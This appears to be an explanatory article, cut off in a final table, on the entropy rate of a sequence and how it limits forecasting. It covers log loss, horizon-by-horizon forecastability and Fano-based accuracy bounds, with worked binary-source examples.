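# Measuring how forecastable a sequence is from its entropy rate, without choosing a forecasting model

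## What is the entropy rate of a sequence?

The entropy rate of a sequence is the average uncertainty about its next value, given all the earlier ones. It comes from information theory and is measured in bits per symbol. A sequence that repeats one pattern forever has an entropy rate of zero. Tosses of a fair coin have an entropy rate of one bit per toss, the highest possible with two symbols. English text and people's daily movements fall between these extremes. The entropy rate is useful to forecasters because it depends only on the process behind the sequence, so it limits every forecasting method, whereas one model's error shows only how well that model did.

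The idea dates from 1948, when Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked how much capacity a communication line needs for messages with known statistics. In English, E is far more common than Q, and TH more common than XP, so a good code can reduce the capacity needed. To measure this saving, Shannon modeled the origin of a message as a source, a random process that emits one symbol after another, with probabilities that may depend on earlier symbols. The same model can describe sequences that aren't messages, such as a daily record of "wet" and "dry".

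### Entropy and conditional entropy

An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise. Heads on a fair coin has probability 1/2 and carries 1 bit. An outcome with a chance of one in eight carries 3 bits, as much as three fair tosses in a row. Entropy is the average of this surprise over everything that could happen:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, heads carries 0.515 bits and tails carries 1.737, so the entropy is the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits. A coin with a 90% chance of heads has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. With m possible outcomes, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ m bits.

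Shannon showed that −Σ p log p is the only measure, up to a choice of unit, that meets three requirements. It should vary continuously with the probabilities, it should grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and if a choice is split into two stages, its value for the whole choice should be the weighted sum of its values for the stages. He attached little weight to this derivation, though, and wrote that the definition's real justification would lie in its implications.

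Most of what follows, for a forecaster, concerns uncertainty in the light of other information. Suppose a pocket holds two coins, one fair and one with a 90% chance of heads, and someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. Heads has an overall probability of 0.7, so an onlooker who did not see which coin came out faces 0.881 bits of uncertainty. An onlooker who did see it faces 1 bit half of the time and 0.469 bits the other half, or 0.734 bits on average. That average is the conditional entropy of the toss Y given the coin X:

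H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y|x)

Seeing the coin therefore reduces the entropy of the toss by 0.147 bits on average. But an onlooker who learns that the coin is the fair one becomes less sure of the toss, because its entropy rises from 0.881 bits to 1 bit.

Two facts about conditional entropy carry the rest of the theory. One is the chain rule. The probability of a pair is p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), logarithms turn the product into a sum, and averaging gives

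H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X)

The coin and its toss together hold 1 + 0.734 = 1.734 bits. The other fact is that knowledge of X can never raise the average uncertainty about Y, so H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y). Shannon obtained it from the inequality H(X, Y) ≤ H(X) + H(Y): replace the left side by the chain rule, subtract H(X) from both sides, and the result is there. The inequality itself takes one line. Since log₂ t is never more than (t − 1)/ln 2,

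H(X, Y) − H(X) − H(Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x) p(y) / p(x, y)] ≤ (1/ln 2) Σ [p(x) p(y) − p(x, y)] ≤ 0

Equality holds only if X and Y are independent, in which case knowing one is no help with the other.

### Stationary and ergodic sources

A source is stationary if any given block of symbols has the same probability wherever in the sequence it starts. Repeated tosses of one coin are stationary unless the coin wears and its bias drifts.

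Ergodicity is a further condition. A source is ergodic if averages over one long record equal averages over the source as a whole. In Shannon's informal version, every sequence that an ergodic source produces has the same statistical properties, apart from exceptions whose total probability is zero. The pocket with two coins can give a source that is stationary but not ergodic. If someone draws one coin and tosses it forever, every toss has a 0.7 chance of heads as judged before the draw, and the statistics never change. But the share of heads in any actual record will settle at 50% or 90%, not 70%. Shannon called such a source "mixed". *Compressing stationary ergodic sources* (2016), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, gives a more extreme example of a source that picks its first symbol at random and then repeats it forever.

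An ergodic source can have little randomness and can depend on its distant past. For example, a source that alternates 0 and 1 forever, with a fair coin toss deciding which comes first, is ergodic by the definition above, although its first symbol determines all the others. Ergodicity rules out a hidden, one-time choice that changes the long-run statistics. Gao, Kontoyiannis and Bienenstock (2008), in *Estimating the Entropy of Binary Time Series*, regard ergodicity as a minimal assumption because they find it hard to imagine any statistical inference without some trust in long-run averages.

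### Two definitions of the entropy rate

The block definition starts from whole stretches of the sequence. Take the joint entropy of n successive symbols, divide by n, and let n grow:

h = lim H(X₁, …, Xₙ) / n

The conditional definition starts from the forecaster's position. Take the uncertainty about the next symbol given the ones before it, and let that past grow longer:

h = lim H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

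For a stationary source both limits exist and are equal. The lecture notes in Carnegie Mellon University's *Entropy Rates and Asymptotic Equipartition* contain a short proof. Begin with the conditional version and add one more symbol of past. Extra knowledge cannot raise the average uncertainty, so

H(Xₙ₊₁ | X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ H(Xₙ₊₁ | X₂, …, Xₙ)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about a symbol given the n − 1 symbols just before it. In a stationary source, this uncertainty does not depend on the symbol's position in the sequence, so it equals H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁). The conditional entropies therefore never increase as the past lengthens. Since they also cannot fall below zero, they must have a limit.

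The chain rule, applied n times, then connects the two definitions:

H(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + H(X₂ | X₁) + … + H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

The block entropy per symbol, which is the block entropy divided by n, is the average of the first n conditional entropies. If the conditional entropies approach a limit h as n grows, their average approaches the same limit, because the early terms count for less and less.

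The block figure usually approaches the entropy rate more slowly than the conditional figure, because it is a running average that still contains the early, larger terms. For the same reason, it can never be smaller than the conditional figure for the same n. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) illustrates the lag with a source that repeats a fixed pattern of 16 symbols from a random starting point. Twelve symbols are enough to show where in the pattern the sequence stands, so from then on the next symbol is certain and the conditional entropy is zero. The 4 bits of uncertainty about the starting point remain in the block entropy, where they amount to 0.33 bits per symbol in blocks of 12 and 0.04 in blocks of 100.

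Even the conditional entropy can converge slowly to the entropy rate. Another of Crutchfield and Feldman's sources emits two fair random bits, then a third that is 1 exactly when the two differ, and repeats. Its entropy rate is 2/3 of a bit per symbol, since one symbol in three follows from the two before it. But single symbols and pairs look just like fair coin tosses, at 1 bit per symbol. The pattern first appears in blocks of three, and only faintly, because the observer must also work out which symbols are the third ones. The conditional entropy's excess over 2/3 then shrinks by about half for every three additional past symbols, without ever reaching zero.

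### A source with no two 1s in a row

A complete calculation is possible for a simpler source that emits only 0s and 1s. After a 0, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 1, it is always 0. A typical stretch is 010010001010. Researchers call this source the golden mean process because the number of permitted strings (2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 for lengths one to five) grows with each added symbol by a factor that approaches the golden ratio. They usually define it with the roles of 0 and 1 exchanged.

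How often does each symbol occur? A 1 can only come after a 0, and it does so half of the time, so the share of 1s is half the share of 0s. The symbols are thus 0 two thirds of the time and 1 one third of the time. An observer who knows these shares and nothing else faces

H(X) = −(2/3) log₂ (2/3) − (1/3) log₂ (1/3) = 0.918 bits

An observer who also sees the latest symbol is better off. After a 0 the uncertainty is that of a fair toss, 1 bit. After a 1 there is none. Earlier symbols add nothing, since the rules mention only the latest one, and so

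h = (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 = 0.667 bits per symbol

Knowing the past reduces the uncertainty by 0.918 − 0.667 = 0.25 bits per symbol. This reduction is the forecastability of the source, the part of the uncertainty that a forecaster could eliminate.

The block definition gives the same rate in the limit of long blocks. The pairs 00, 01 and 10 each have probability 1/3, and 11 never occurs, so the entropy of a pair is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Each further symbol adds exactly 2/3 of a bit, so the entropy per symbol approaches 2/3 of a bit as the block grows.

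| Block length n | Block entropy (bits) | Block entropy per symbol | Uncertainty about the nth symbol given those before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 0.792 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 2.252 | 0.751 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 6.918 | 0.692 | 0.667 |
| 100 | 66.918 | 0.669 | 0.667 |

Shannon defined the entropy h of a source with a finite number of internal states as the average entropy of the next symbol in each state, weighted by how often the source is in that state. He then proved that the block and conditional limits give the same number from the statistics of the symbols alone. This matters to forecasters because they can usually observe only the symbols.

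The source's uncertainty varies widely around its average of 0.667 bits and never equals that average at any single moment. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) follows the same source one observation at a time, and the uncertainty drops to zero whenever the symbol that cannot repeat has just appeared.

The entropy calculated from symbol frequencies alone can also be far higher than the entropy rate. Let q be the chance that another 0 follows a 0, in place of the even chance above. The entropy rate is then H(q)/(2 − q), where H(q) is the entropy of a coin with bias q. This formula also appears in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009). With q = 0.1, the source nearly alternates. It emits 0 about 53% of the time, so the symbol frequencies give an entropy of 0.998 bits, almost that of a fair coin. The entropy rate is only 0.247 bits, because knowing the previous symbol removes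 about three quarters of the apparent uncertainty.

Crutchfield and Feldman use the word "predictability" differently, which can cause confusion. They give the even-chance source a predictability of 1/3 of a bit because they subtract h from the 1 bit that two equally likely symbols would have. Their figure combines 0.25 bits from knowing the past with 0.08 bits from 0 being the more common symbol.

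### Why one long record can reveal the entropy rate

Both definitions refer to probabilities, which describe everything the source might have produced. A forecaster normally has one record of what it did produce. The bridge between them is the Shannon-McMillan-Breiman theorem. For a stationary and ergodic source with finitely many symbols, and with probability one,

−(1/n) log₂ p(x₁ … xₙ) → h as n → ∞

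The surprise of a record, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the source assigns to it. For almost every record the source produces, the surprise divided by the record's length approaches the entropy rate as the record grows.

In the source with no two 1s in a row, a 0 is followed by a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, so the symbol after each 0 halves the record's probability. A 1 is always followed by a 0, which leaves the probability unchanged. The record's surprise in bits is therefore the number of 0s before the last position, plus a small contribution from the first symbol. The stretch 010010001010 has seven such 0s and begins with a 0, which had probability 2/3, so its surprise is 7 + 0.585 = 7.585 bits, or 0.632 bits per symbol. As the record grows, the share of 0s tends to two thirds, so the surprise per symbol tends to 0.667 bits.

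Shannon proved the result for sources of this kind, in which a finite state summarizes the relevant past. Brockway McMillan in 1953 and Leo Breiman in 1957 extended it to ergodic sources in general (Nies, 2018, *Logic Blog 2017*). The extension is difficult because the surprise of a record is the sum of the surprises of its symbols, each given all the symbols before it, and with unlimited memory each term depends on a longer past than the one before. The ordinary law of large numbers does not apply, since it concerns averages of one fixed quantity observed repeatedly. According to Carnegie Mellon University's notes, Breiman's first proof contained an error, and he had to publish a correction.

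They prefer a later argument by Paul Algoet and Thomas Cover, which bounds the surprise per symbol between two quantities that do obey the ordinary law. The upper bound comes from a simplified source in which each symbol depends only on the previous k, and it tends to the conditional entropy given k past symbols. The lower bound comes from conditioning the record on the infinite past, and it tends to h. As k grows, the conditional entropy falls to h, so the surprise per symbol must also tend to h.

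Almost all the long sequences a source produces therefore have about the same probability. For length n, that probability is near 2^(−nh), and there are roughly 2^(nh) such sequences. For the example source and n = 100, that is about 10²⁰ of the roughly 10³⁰ possible sequences of two symbols.

The theorem requires ergodicity. When someone draws one coin from the pocket and tosses it forever, the entropy rate is 0.734 bits, the average over the two coins, but the surprise per toss in any actual record tends to either 1 bit or 0.469 bits, depending on which coin was drawn. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and the p in its formula is the source's true probability, which someone with only the record must estimate.

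## Why can no forecasting method do better than the entropy rate allows?

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability to each possible next symbol. Under log loss, the penalty is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the symbol that came. This is the surprise of the outcome, calculated from the forecaster's probability instead of the true one. Any forecaster's expected loss can therefore be split into a part that comes from the source and a part that comes from the forecaster's mistakes.

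### The two parts of a forecaster's loss

Take one particular past. Let p(x) be the true probability that x comes next, and q(x) the probability the forecaster gives it. The expected loss is then

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the next symbol given that past, which the forecaster cannot influence. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, written D(p‖q). It is the average number of extra bits the forecaster needs when it uses q and the true distribution is p.

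The divergence is never negative. The proof uses the same inequality as before, log₂ t ≤ (t − 1)/ln 2:

−D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)] ≤ (1/ln 2) Σ [q(x) − p(x)] ≤ 0

The last step holds because the true probabilities sum to 1 and the forecaster's probabilities sum to at most 1. The divergence is zero only if q(x) = p(x) for every symbol. It is infinite if the forecaster gives zero probability to a symbol that can occur.

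Averaging over all possible pasts gives the central result:

expected log loss = H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁) + average of D(p‖q)

For a stationary source, the conditional entropy falls toward h as the past lengthens and never drops below it. Therefore, no forecasting method that uses only the sequence's own past can have an expected loss below h, however complex the method is.

The source with no two 1s in a row has an entropy rate of 0.667 bits per symbol. Suppose a forecaster knows that a 0 always follows a 1, but believes that a 1 follows a 0 only 30% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. After each 0, the divergence is 0.126 bits. Two thirds of the symbols are 0s, so the mistake adds an average of 0.084 bits per symbol, raising the expected loss to 0.751 bits. Better estimates could remove the 0.084 bits, but not the other 0.667.

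Over a short record, a forecaster can beat the true probabilities by luck, but is unlikely to do so by much. Let Q be the product of the probabilities the forecaster gave to the symbols that occurred, and let P be the same product for the true probabilities. The average of Q/P over everything the source might produce is ΣP × (Q/P) = ΣQ, which is at most 1. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 has at most a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of reaching 2ᵏ. So a forecaster who settles on a method in advance has less than one chance in a thousand of finishing 10 bits ahead of the true probabilities (Q/P ≥ 2¹⁰), however long the record is.

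### Why one model's error is a weaker guide

A model's measured loss is the sum of the two parts, so the loss alone doesn't show how large each one is. This can be very misleading. For example, suppose an artificial source generates each new bit by taking the exclusive-or of the previous two (1 if they differ, 0 if they match) and then flipping the result with a probability of 5%. Without flips, the sequence would either repeat 011 forever or stay at 0. Each flip either switches the sequence to the other pattern or shifts its position in the repeating 011.

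The four pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 occur equally often in the long run. Given only the latest bit, the bit before it is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is the exclusive-or of the two. A model that uses only the latest bit can predict the sequence no better than it could predict tosses of a fair coin. Its best possible loss is 1 bit per symbol, and its guesses are right 50% of the time.

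With the latest two bits, the next one is nearly settled. The exclusive-or is right 95% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is

h = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.286 bits per symbol

So 0.714 of the 1 bit that the first model loses is avoidable. But the model would also lose 1 bit per toss on a real fair coin, where none of the loss is avoidable, so its score alone can't distinguish the two cases. A more elaborate model would not help if its only input were still the latest bit.

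The bit two places back is just as useless by itself. The bit three places back, however, predicts the new bit well. Applying the rule twice cancels out the bits in between, so the new bit equals the one three places back unless exactly one of two possible flips occurred, which leaves a 90.5% chance of a match. A model that uses only this bit has a loss of 0.453 bits. An analyst who checked for correlations only one and two steps back would have concluded that the sequence was noise.

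Crutchfield and Feldman describe this kind of failure as converting missed regularities into apparent randomness. They also list other ways an observer can make a process look more random than it is, such as using inaccurate instruments, taking too few measurements or choosing a poor representation. A square wave, for example, is trivial to predict, but an observer who describes it as a sum of sine waves needs infinitely many and makes errors by stopping early.

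The same ambiguity arises with real data. Feistel, Domagk and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting*, call the best accuracy the data permit "intrinsic" predictability and the accuracy of a particular model "realized" predictability. They point out that a large error can come from either an inadequate model or a series that is hard to predict. They ran eight forecasting models on 2,807 weekly series of voltage and current measurements from the German transmission grid. The models' average percentage errors ranged from 17.6% to 23.9%, and a benchmark that repeats the value from the same week a year earlier came third, at 18.8%. These errors could mean that the series contain little beyond a yearly cycle. They could also mean that all eight models miss the same structure, since the researchers chose them because they break a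 series into components such as trend and season.

Average loss can also mislead when forecasters are tested on different series. A perfect forecaster of the source with no two 1s in a row loses 0.667 bits per symbol, while the crude model that looks three bits back in the exclusive-or source loses only 0.453, so a ranking by average loss would put the crude model first. Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make this objection to forecasting leaderboards in *Beyond Model Ranking*, because average errors mix a model's ability with the difficulty of the test data.

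Knowing the limit would solve both problems. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) give the practical reason for wanting to know it in their review of the field, *Predictability of Complex Systems*. Better methods are worth looking for when the best existing one is far from the limit, but further work on methods will gain little when the gap is small, even if accuracy is still poor.

### Forecastability at each horizon

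By the result above, the forecastability of a source, H(X) − h, is the most that any method can reduce expected log loss compared with a forecaster who knows only how often each symbol occurs. It is 0.714 bits for the exclusive-or source and 0.25 bits for the source with no two 1s in a row.

According to DelSole and Tippett (2017), in *Predictability in a changing climate*, the relative entropy between two sets of probabilities is also the difference in the rate at which the best investment strategy can double an investor's wealth. For the source with no two 1s in a row, a bettor who uses the past would thus gain one extra doubling about every four rounds over a bettor who uses only the symbol frequencies.

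Many forecasters need to look further than one step ahead. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, defines forecastability separately for each horizon. For a value k steps ahead,

F(k) = H(Xₜ₊ₖ) − H(Xₜ₊ₖ | information available at time t)

Information theorists call this difference the mutual information between the future value and the available information. As Catt acknowledges, Timothy DelSole showed in his 2004 work on climate predictability that it equals the largest possible reduction in expected log loss. Catt's contribution is to turn this identity into a set of tools that forecasters can, in principle, apply before choosing a model.

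The simplest illustration is a first-order autoregressive series, or AR(1), in which each value is φ times the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise. A forecast k steps ahead leaves a fraction 1 − φ²ᵏ of the variance unexplained. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends on its variance only through the term ½ log₂ (variance), so

F(k) = −½ log₂ (1 − φ²ᵏ)

The units of measurement cancel, and so does the size of the noise. With φ = 0.3, forecastability is 0.068 bits one step ahead and 0.006 bits two steps ahead, so there's almost nothing for a better method to find after the first step. With φ = 0.95, it is 1.68 bits at one step, 0.79 at four, 0.32 at ten and 0.03 at thirty. (Catt works in nats, which are 1.44 bits each, and the paper's text has more than 0.5 nats at ten steps and more than 0.1 beyond thirty. Those figures are too high: the paper's own formula gives 0.22 and 0.02.)

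Forecasters rarely use the whole past. Catt shows that a forecaster who uses only the last m values loses exactly the information about the next value that the older values would have added. In the exclusive-or source, a forecaster who uses only the last bit loses all 0.714 bits of information that the past contains about the next one, while a forecaster who uses the last two bits loses none.

Catt's other main example is a monthly series that depends on the previous month (coefficient 0.5) and on the same month a year earlier (0.8). If the forecaster uses only the latest value, forecastability nearly vanishes six months ahead and then returns at twelve. The figures below add the limit for a forecaster who uses the whole past.

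| Months ahead | Forecastability from the latest value only (bits) | Forecastability from the whole past (bits) | Cost of the short window (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.00 |

Catt concludes that predictive information can disappear at some horizons and re-emerge at longer ones. That is true for a forecaster with a short window, but it can't happen to one who uses the whole past of a stationary source. Forecasting seven months ahead from today is the same task as forecasting six months ahead with the latest month's value missing, and a missing value can only hurt. The dip at six months comes from ignoring last year's data. (Catt's text says that the short window costs most at the seasonal horizons, but the calculation shows that it costs almost nothing there.)

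Catt compares a method with the limit by dividing the improvement it achieves over the symbol frequencies by the improvement available, and calls the result the exploitation ratio. In the exclusive-or source, the model that looks only at the latest bit has a ratio of zero. The model that looks three bits back reduces the loss from 1 bit to 0.453, which is 77% of the available 0.714 bits. The ratio is negative if a model predicts worse than the symbol frequencies do.

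The ratio is only as accurate as its denominator, the true forecastability, which is known in a constructed example but has to be estimated from real data. That estimate can be too high or too low. Catt, who tested the approach on more than 42,000 series, considers it most workable with at most three past values and at least 200 observations, but an estimate from three past values doesn't measure how much a fourth would add.

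### The limit depends on the information set

An ordinary toss of a fair coin is unpredictable because its outcome is independent of what an onlooker can observe beforehand. DelSole and Tippett note that a carefully built machine can toss a coin with a predictable result. Every limit in this theory similarly depends on what information the forecaster has. The limit set by the entropy rate applies when that information is only the sequence's past.

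So the exclusive-or source's entropy rate of 0.286 bits limits everyone who has only the bits. If a second device generated the flips, someone who could read it a moment in advance would forecast every bit correctly. That would be a different forecasting problem, with an entropy of zero, so it would not contradict the limit. DelSole and Tippett give hurricanes as a real example. Before satellites, many hurricanes over the ocean went unobserved, so it was hard to predict where they would reach land. Satellite images later made skillful predictions possible, although hurricanes had not changed.

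The two ways to improve a forecast are thus to use a better method and to add new variables. An earlier paper, *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026), illustrates the difference with an invented monthly series in which forecasting is worthwhile at one to four and eleven to thirteen months ahead. No change of method makes it worthwhile at five to ten months. But adding an outside indicator that is related to the series six to eight months later makes forecasting worthwhile at those three horizons too.

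Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, measure how much a second series Y helps forecast a series X. This is the uncertainty about the next X given the past of X, minus the uncertainty given the past of both. Its average over time is the directed information from Y to X. The measure cannot be negative, so adding a variable never raises the lowest achievable loss, although doing so may still make a real model with limited data worse.

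Processing the information, by contrast, cannot lower the limit. If a forecaster replaces the past with a summary of it, forecastability stays the same or falls. In the exclusive-or source, the sum of the last two bits keeps all of the forecastability, because a sum of 1 means that the bits differ, while the latest bit alone keeps none. A forecast is itself a summary of the past, so the information in an imperfect forecast cannot exceed the predictability of the true system. DelSole's follow-up paper, *Predictability and Information Theory. Part II*, develops this bound.

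### Other ways of scoring forecasts

The entropy rate gives the exact limit only for log loss. Other ways of scoring forecasts have different limits, which the entropy rate does not determine exactly. For example, it only bounds the best achievable share of correct guesses.

*On Experiments* (2025) treats the lowest expected loss that a forecaster can reach without any observation as an entropy for the chosen score. Under log loss this is Shannon's entropy, and under squared error it is the variance. Feng and colleagues define intrinsic predictability as the share of the variance that an ideal forecast would remove. In the exclusive-or source, the ideal forecast is 0.95 or 0.05, and it removes 81% of the variance. The best linear forecast can use only the bits three, six, nine and so on places back, and it removes 66%. Because the ideal reference level can't be computed for real data, the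 one that Feng and colleagues use in practice counts only linear relationships, so a good model can exceed it.

Log loss has an advantage over accuracy besides its convenient mathematics. If some information can't help tell two outcomes apart, merging them doesn't change the information's measured value. Suppose tomorrow has a 40% chance of being dry, a 30% chance of light rain and a 30% chance of heavy rain. A satellite image shows for certain whether it will rain, but not how hard. Without the image, the best guess is "dry", which is right 40% of the time. With it, the best guess is right 70% of the time, a gain of 30 percentage points. If we treat the two kinds of rain as one outcome, the best guess is right 60% of the time without the image and 100% with it. The gain is now 40 points, although the image shows the same thing as before. Under log loss, the gain is 0.971 bits in both cases.

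Jiao and colleagues required that merging or relabeling outcomes in this way, without losing anything the observation reveals, never increase the observation's value. They proved that with three or more possible outcomes, mutual information is the only measure of value that satisfies this requirement, up to a constant factor. Log loss is the score that produces mutual information. With two outcomes, the requirement is much weaker, and a family of other measures also satisfies it.

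Catt makes a stronger claim, that when forecastability is close to zero, no method can materially improve on the long-run frequencies under any loss. The argument uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that when forecastability is low, the probabilities given the past are close to the unconditional ones. For the AR(1) series with φ = 0.3, two steps ahead, the past can change the probability of any event by at most 4.5 percentage points on average. This bound supports the claim when all mistakes do about the same harm, but not for rare disasters. For example, suppose a flood comes on one day in 10,000 and always follows an unmistakable sign the day before. The forecastability of "flood or no flood" is only 0.0015 bits per day, because always forecasting "almost certainly no flood" already has a tiny average loss. Yet a town that reads the sign can save everyone in it. DelSole and Tippett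 separate predictability from usefulness for a similar reason. Without predictability, a forecast adds nothing to the long-run frequencies, but the value of forecasting a predictable event depends on who uses the forecast.

### When the source itself changes

The loss splits into the source's part and the method's part at every moment, even if the source isn't stationary. Treating the entropy rate as one fixed number does require a stationary source, because the limit changes if the source changes over time.

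Suppose the flip rate in the exclusive-or source rises from 5% to 20% halfway through a record. The lower limit on expected loss then rises from 0.286 to 0.722 bits per symbol. A forecaster who keeps giving the exclusive-or a 95% chance will have an expected loss of 0.924 bits. This is an increase of 0.637 bits, of which 0.435 comes from the change in the source and 0.202 could have been avoided with a correct forecast. The entropy rate for the whole record is about 0.504 bits, which is too high for the first half and too low for the second.

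Choosing a baseline is also difficult in climate science. DelSole and Tippett compare a forecast with the climatological distribution, which describes the weather to expect on a given date without any recent observations. This distribution already contains the seasons, so a forecaster gets no credit for predicting that summer will be warmer than winter. It also contains the warming from greenhouse gases, so a correct prediction of global warming would count as no predictability. DelSole and Tippett therefore add a second term to this comparison, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the climatological distribution at the future date and the one today. The first term shrinks as the horizon grows, but the second can increase, so the total can be higher for a distant decade than for a near one.

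Feng and colleagues found that the difficulty of standard forecasting benchmarks also varies substantially over time and between variables, which they call "predictability drift". As a result, the same model's error can rise or fall from one test period to the next.

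## How is the entropy rate turned into a highest possible share of correct forecasts?

A forecast often has to be a single guess, as when a phone loads a map of its owner's next stop in advance. The share of such guesses that can be right has an upper limit, which is calculated from the entropy rate and the number of different symbols that could come next. This limit is sometimes far above what any forecaster could achieve.

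### Best accuracy

Given one particular past, the best guess is the likeliest next symbol, and the chance that it is right is that symbol's probability. Best accuracy, written Π, is the average of this top probability over all possible pasts. In the source with no two 1s in a row, the top probability is 1/2 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so

Π = (2/3) × (1/2) + (1/3) × 1 = 0.667

Randomly varying the guess is never more accurate, on average, than always guessing the most probable symbol. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, calling heads at random on 70% of the tosses is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while always calling heads is right 70% of the time. In general, a forecaster who guesses symbol x with probability g(x) is right with probability Σ p(x) g(x), which can't exceed the largest p(x). Dębowski and Steifer (2020), in *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf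 Random Points*, give a version of this limit for individual records. With probability one, no forecasting rule has a long-run error rate below 1 − Π on a record from a stationary ergodic source.

### From entropy to an accuracy limit

Suppose a forecaster guesses the next symbol and is wrong with probability e. A friend who saw the outcome now has to tell the forecaster what it was. The friend can start with whether the guess was right, which takes H(e) bits on average, where H(e) is the entropy of a coin with bias e. If the guess was wrong, the friend must also say which of the other C − 1 symbols came, which takes at most log₂(C − 1) bits. Together these messages remove all of the forecaster's uncertainty, so they can't contain fewer bits than there were to remove:

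h ≤ H(e) + e log₂(C − 1)

This is Fano's inequality. The 2025 review by Xu and colleagues derives it in another way, which shows where the limit becomes loose. Take one past, and let p be the probability of the likeliest next symbol. The other C − 1 symbols share the remaining 1 − p. For a given p, the entropy is highest when they share it evenly, with (1 − p)/(C − 1) each, and it then equals

F(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(C − 1)

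The true entropy given this past is therefore at most F(p). Averaged over all pasts, the entropy is h and p is Π. Because F is concave (its graph bends downward), the average of F(p) is at most F(Π) by Jensen's inequality. So h ≤ F(Π).

F falls steadily as p rises from 1/C to 1. If F(Π) is at least h, then Π can't be higher than the point where F equals h exactly. That point is the accuracy limit, Πmax:

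h = −Πmax log₂ Πmax − (1 − Πmax) log₂(1 − Πmax) + (1 − Πmax) log₂(C − 1)

The equation has no simple solution in general, but a computer can find Πmax quickly by trying values. With five symbols and h = 2 bits, it can be solved by hand, since an accuracy of 0.5 gives 1 + 0.5 × log₂ 4 = 2, so the limit is 50%.

Researchers have used this conversion widely since 2010, when a team applied it to the movements of mobile phone users and calculated that at most 93% of forecasts could be correct. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Equivalence between Time Series Predictability and Bayes Error Rate*, cite similar work by Meir Feder and Neri Merhav from 1994.

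An error in the estimated entropy rate h carries over to Πmax. If the estimate is too low, Πmax comes out too high, and the limit is still valid but less useful. If the estimate is too high, Πmax can fall below the best achievable accuracy, so a good forecaster can beat the supposed limit. Xu, Zhou and colleagues note that both kinds of error have occurred in practice.

### Why the limit may be out of reach

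Even when the entropy rate is known exactly, the best possible accuracy equals Πmax only under two conditions. After any given past, all symbols other than the most likely one must be equally likely, and the probability of the most likely symbol must be the same after every past. The exclusive-or source with 5% flips meets both conditions. It has two symbols, so only one is less likely, and the best guess is always right with probability 0.95. Its entropy rate of 0.286 bits converts to a Πmax of exactly 95%.

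The source with no two 1s in a row meets only the condition on the less likely symbols. Its entropy rate of 0.667 bits converts to a limit of 82.6%, but the best possible accuracy is 66.7%. No forecasting method can close this gap of 16 percentage points.

The limit of 82.6% is nevertheless the lowest that can be derived from the entropy rate alone, because some source with the same entropy rate attains it. A coin that lands heads 82.6% of the time, with independent tosses, also has an entropy rate of 0.667 bits, and a forecaster who always calls heads is right 82.6% of the time. Two sources can therefore have the same entropy rate but different best accuracies. A source with a higher entropy rate can also be easier to forecast. For example, a coin with a 75% chance of heads is easier to guess than the source with no two 1s in a row, although the coin's entropy rate is higher, at 0.811 bits.

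For sources with two symbols, Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, gives limits on both sides:

H⁻¹(h) ≤ lowest possible error ≤ h/2

Here H⁻¹(h) is the probability of heads, between 0 and 1/2, at which a coin toss has entropy h. The left side is Fano's inequality. The right side holds because H(e) ≥ 2e for e between 0 and 1/2, so the uncertainty at any moment is at least twice the chance of a wrong guess. Averaging over all pasts gives h ≥ 2 × error.

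With h = 0.667, the lowest possible error rate must lie between 17.4% and 33.3%. The biased coin is at the lower end, because its uncertainty is the same before every toss. The source with no two 1s in a row is at the upper end, because its next symbol is always either certain or a fair toss. For two symbols, the limits are never more than 16.1 percentage points apart, so the gap here is close to the largest possible.

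Dębowski and Steifer also state limits for any number of symbols, although their upper limit on the error weakens quickly as that number grows. The simple upper limit of h/2 holds for any number of symbols. If the likeliest symbol has a probability p of at least 1/2, merging all the others into one cannot raise the entropy, and the two-symbol argument applies. If p is below 1/2, every symbol has a surprise of at least −log₂ p bits, which is more than 2(1 − p).

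### How the number of symbols moves the limit

With many symbols, the gap between Πmax and best accuracy can be much larger. Suppose that a listener's next song is always one of four equally likely songs, and that the past determines which four. The entropy rate is 2 bits and the best accuracy is 25%, no matter how many songs the catalog contains. But the accuracy limit changes with the value of C:

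| Number of symbols (C) | Accuracy limit (Πmax) for h = 2 bits |
|---|---|
| 4 | 25% |
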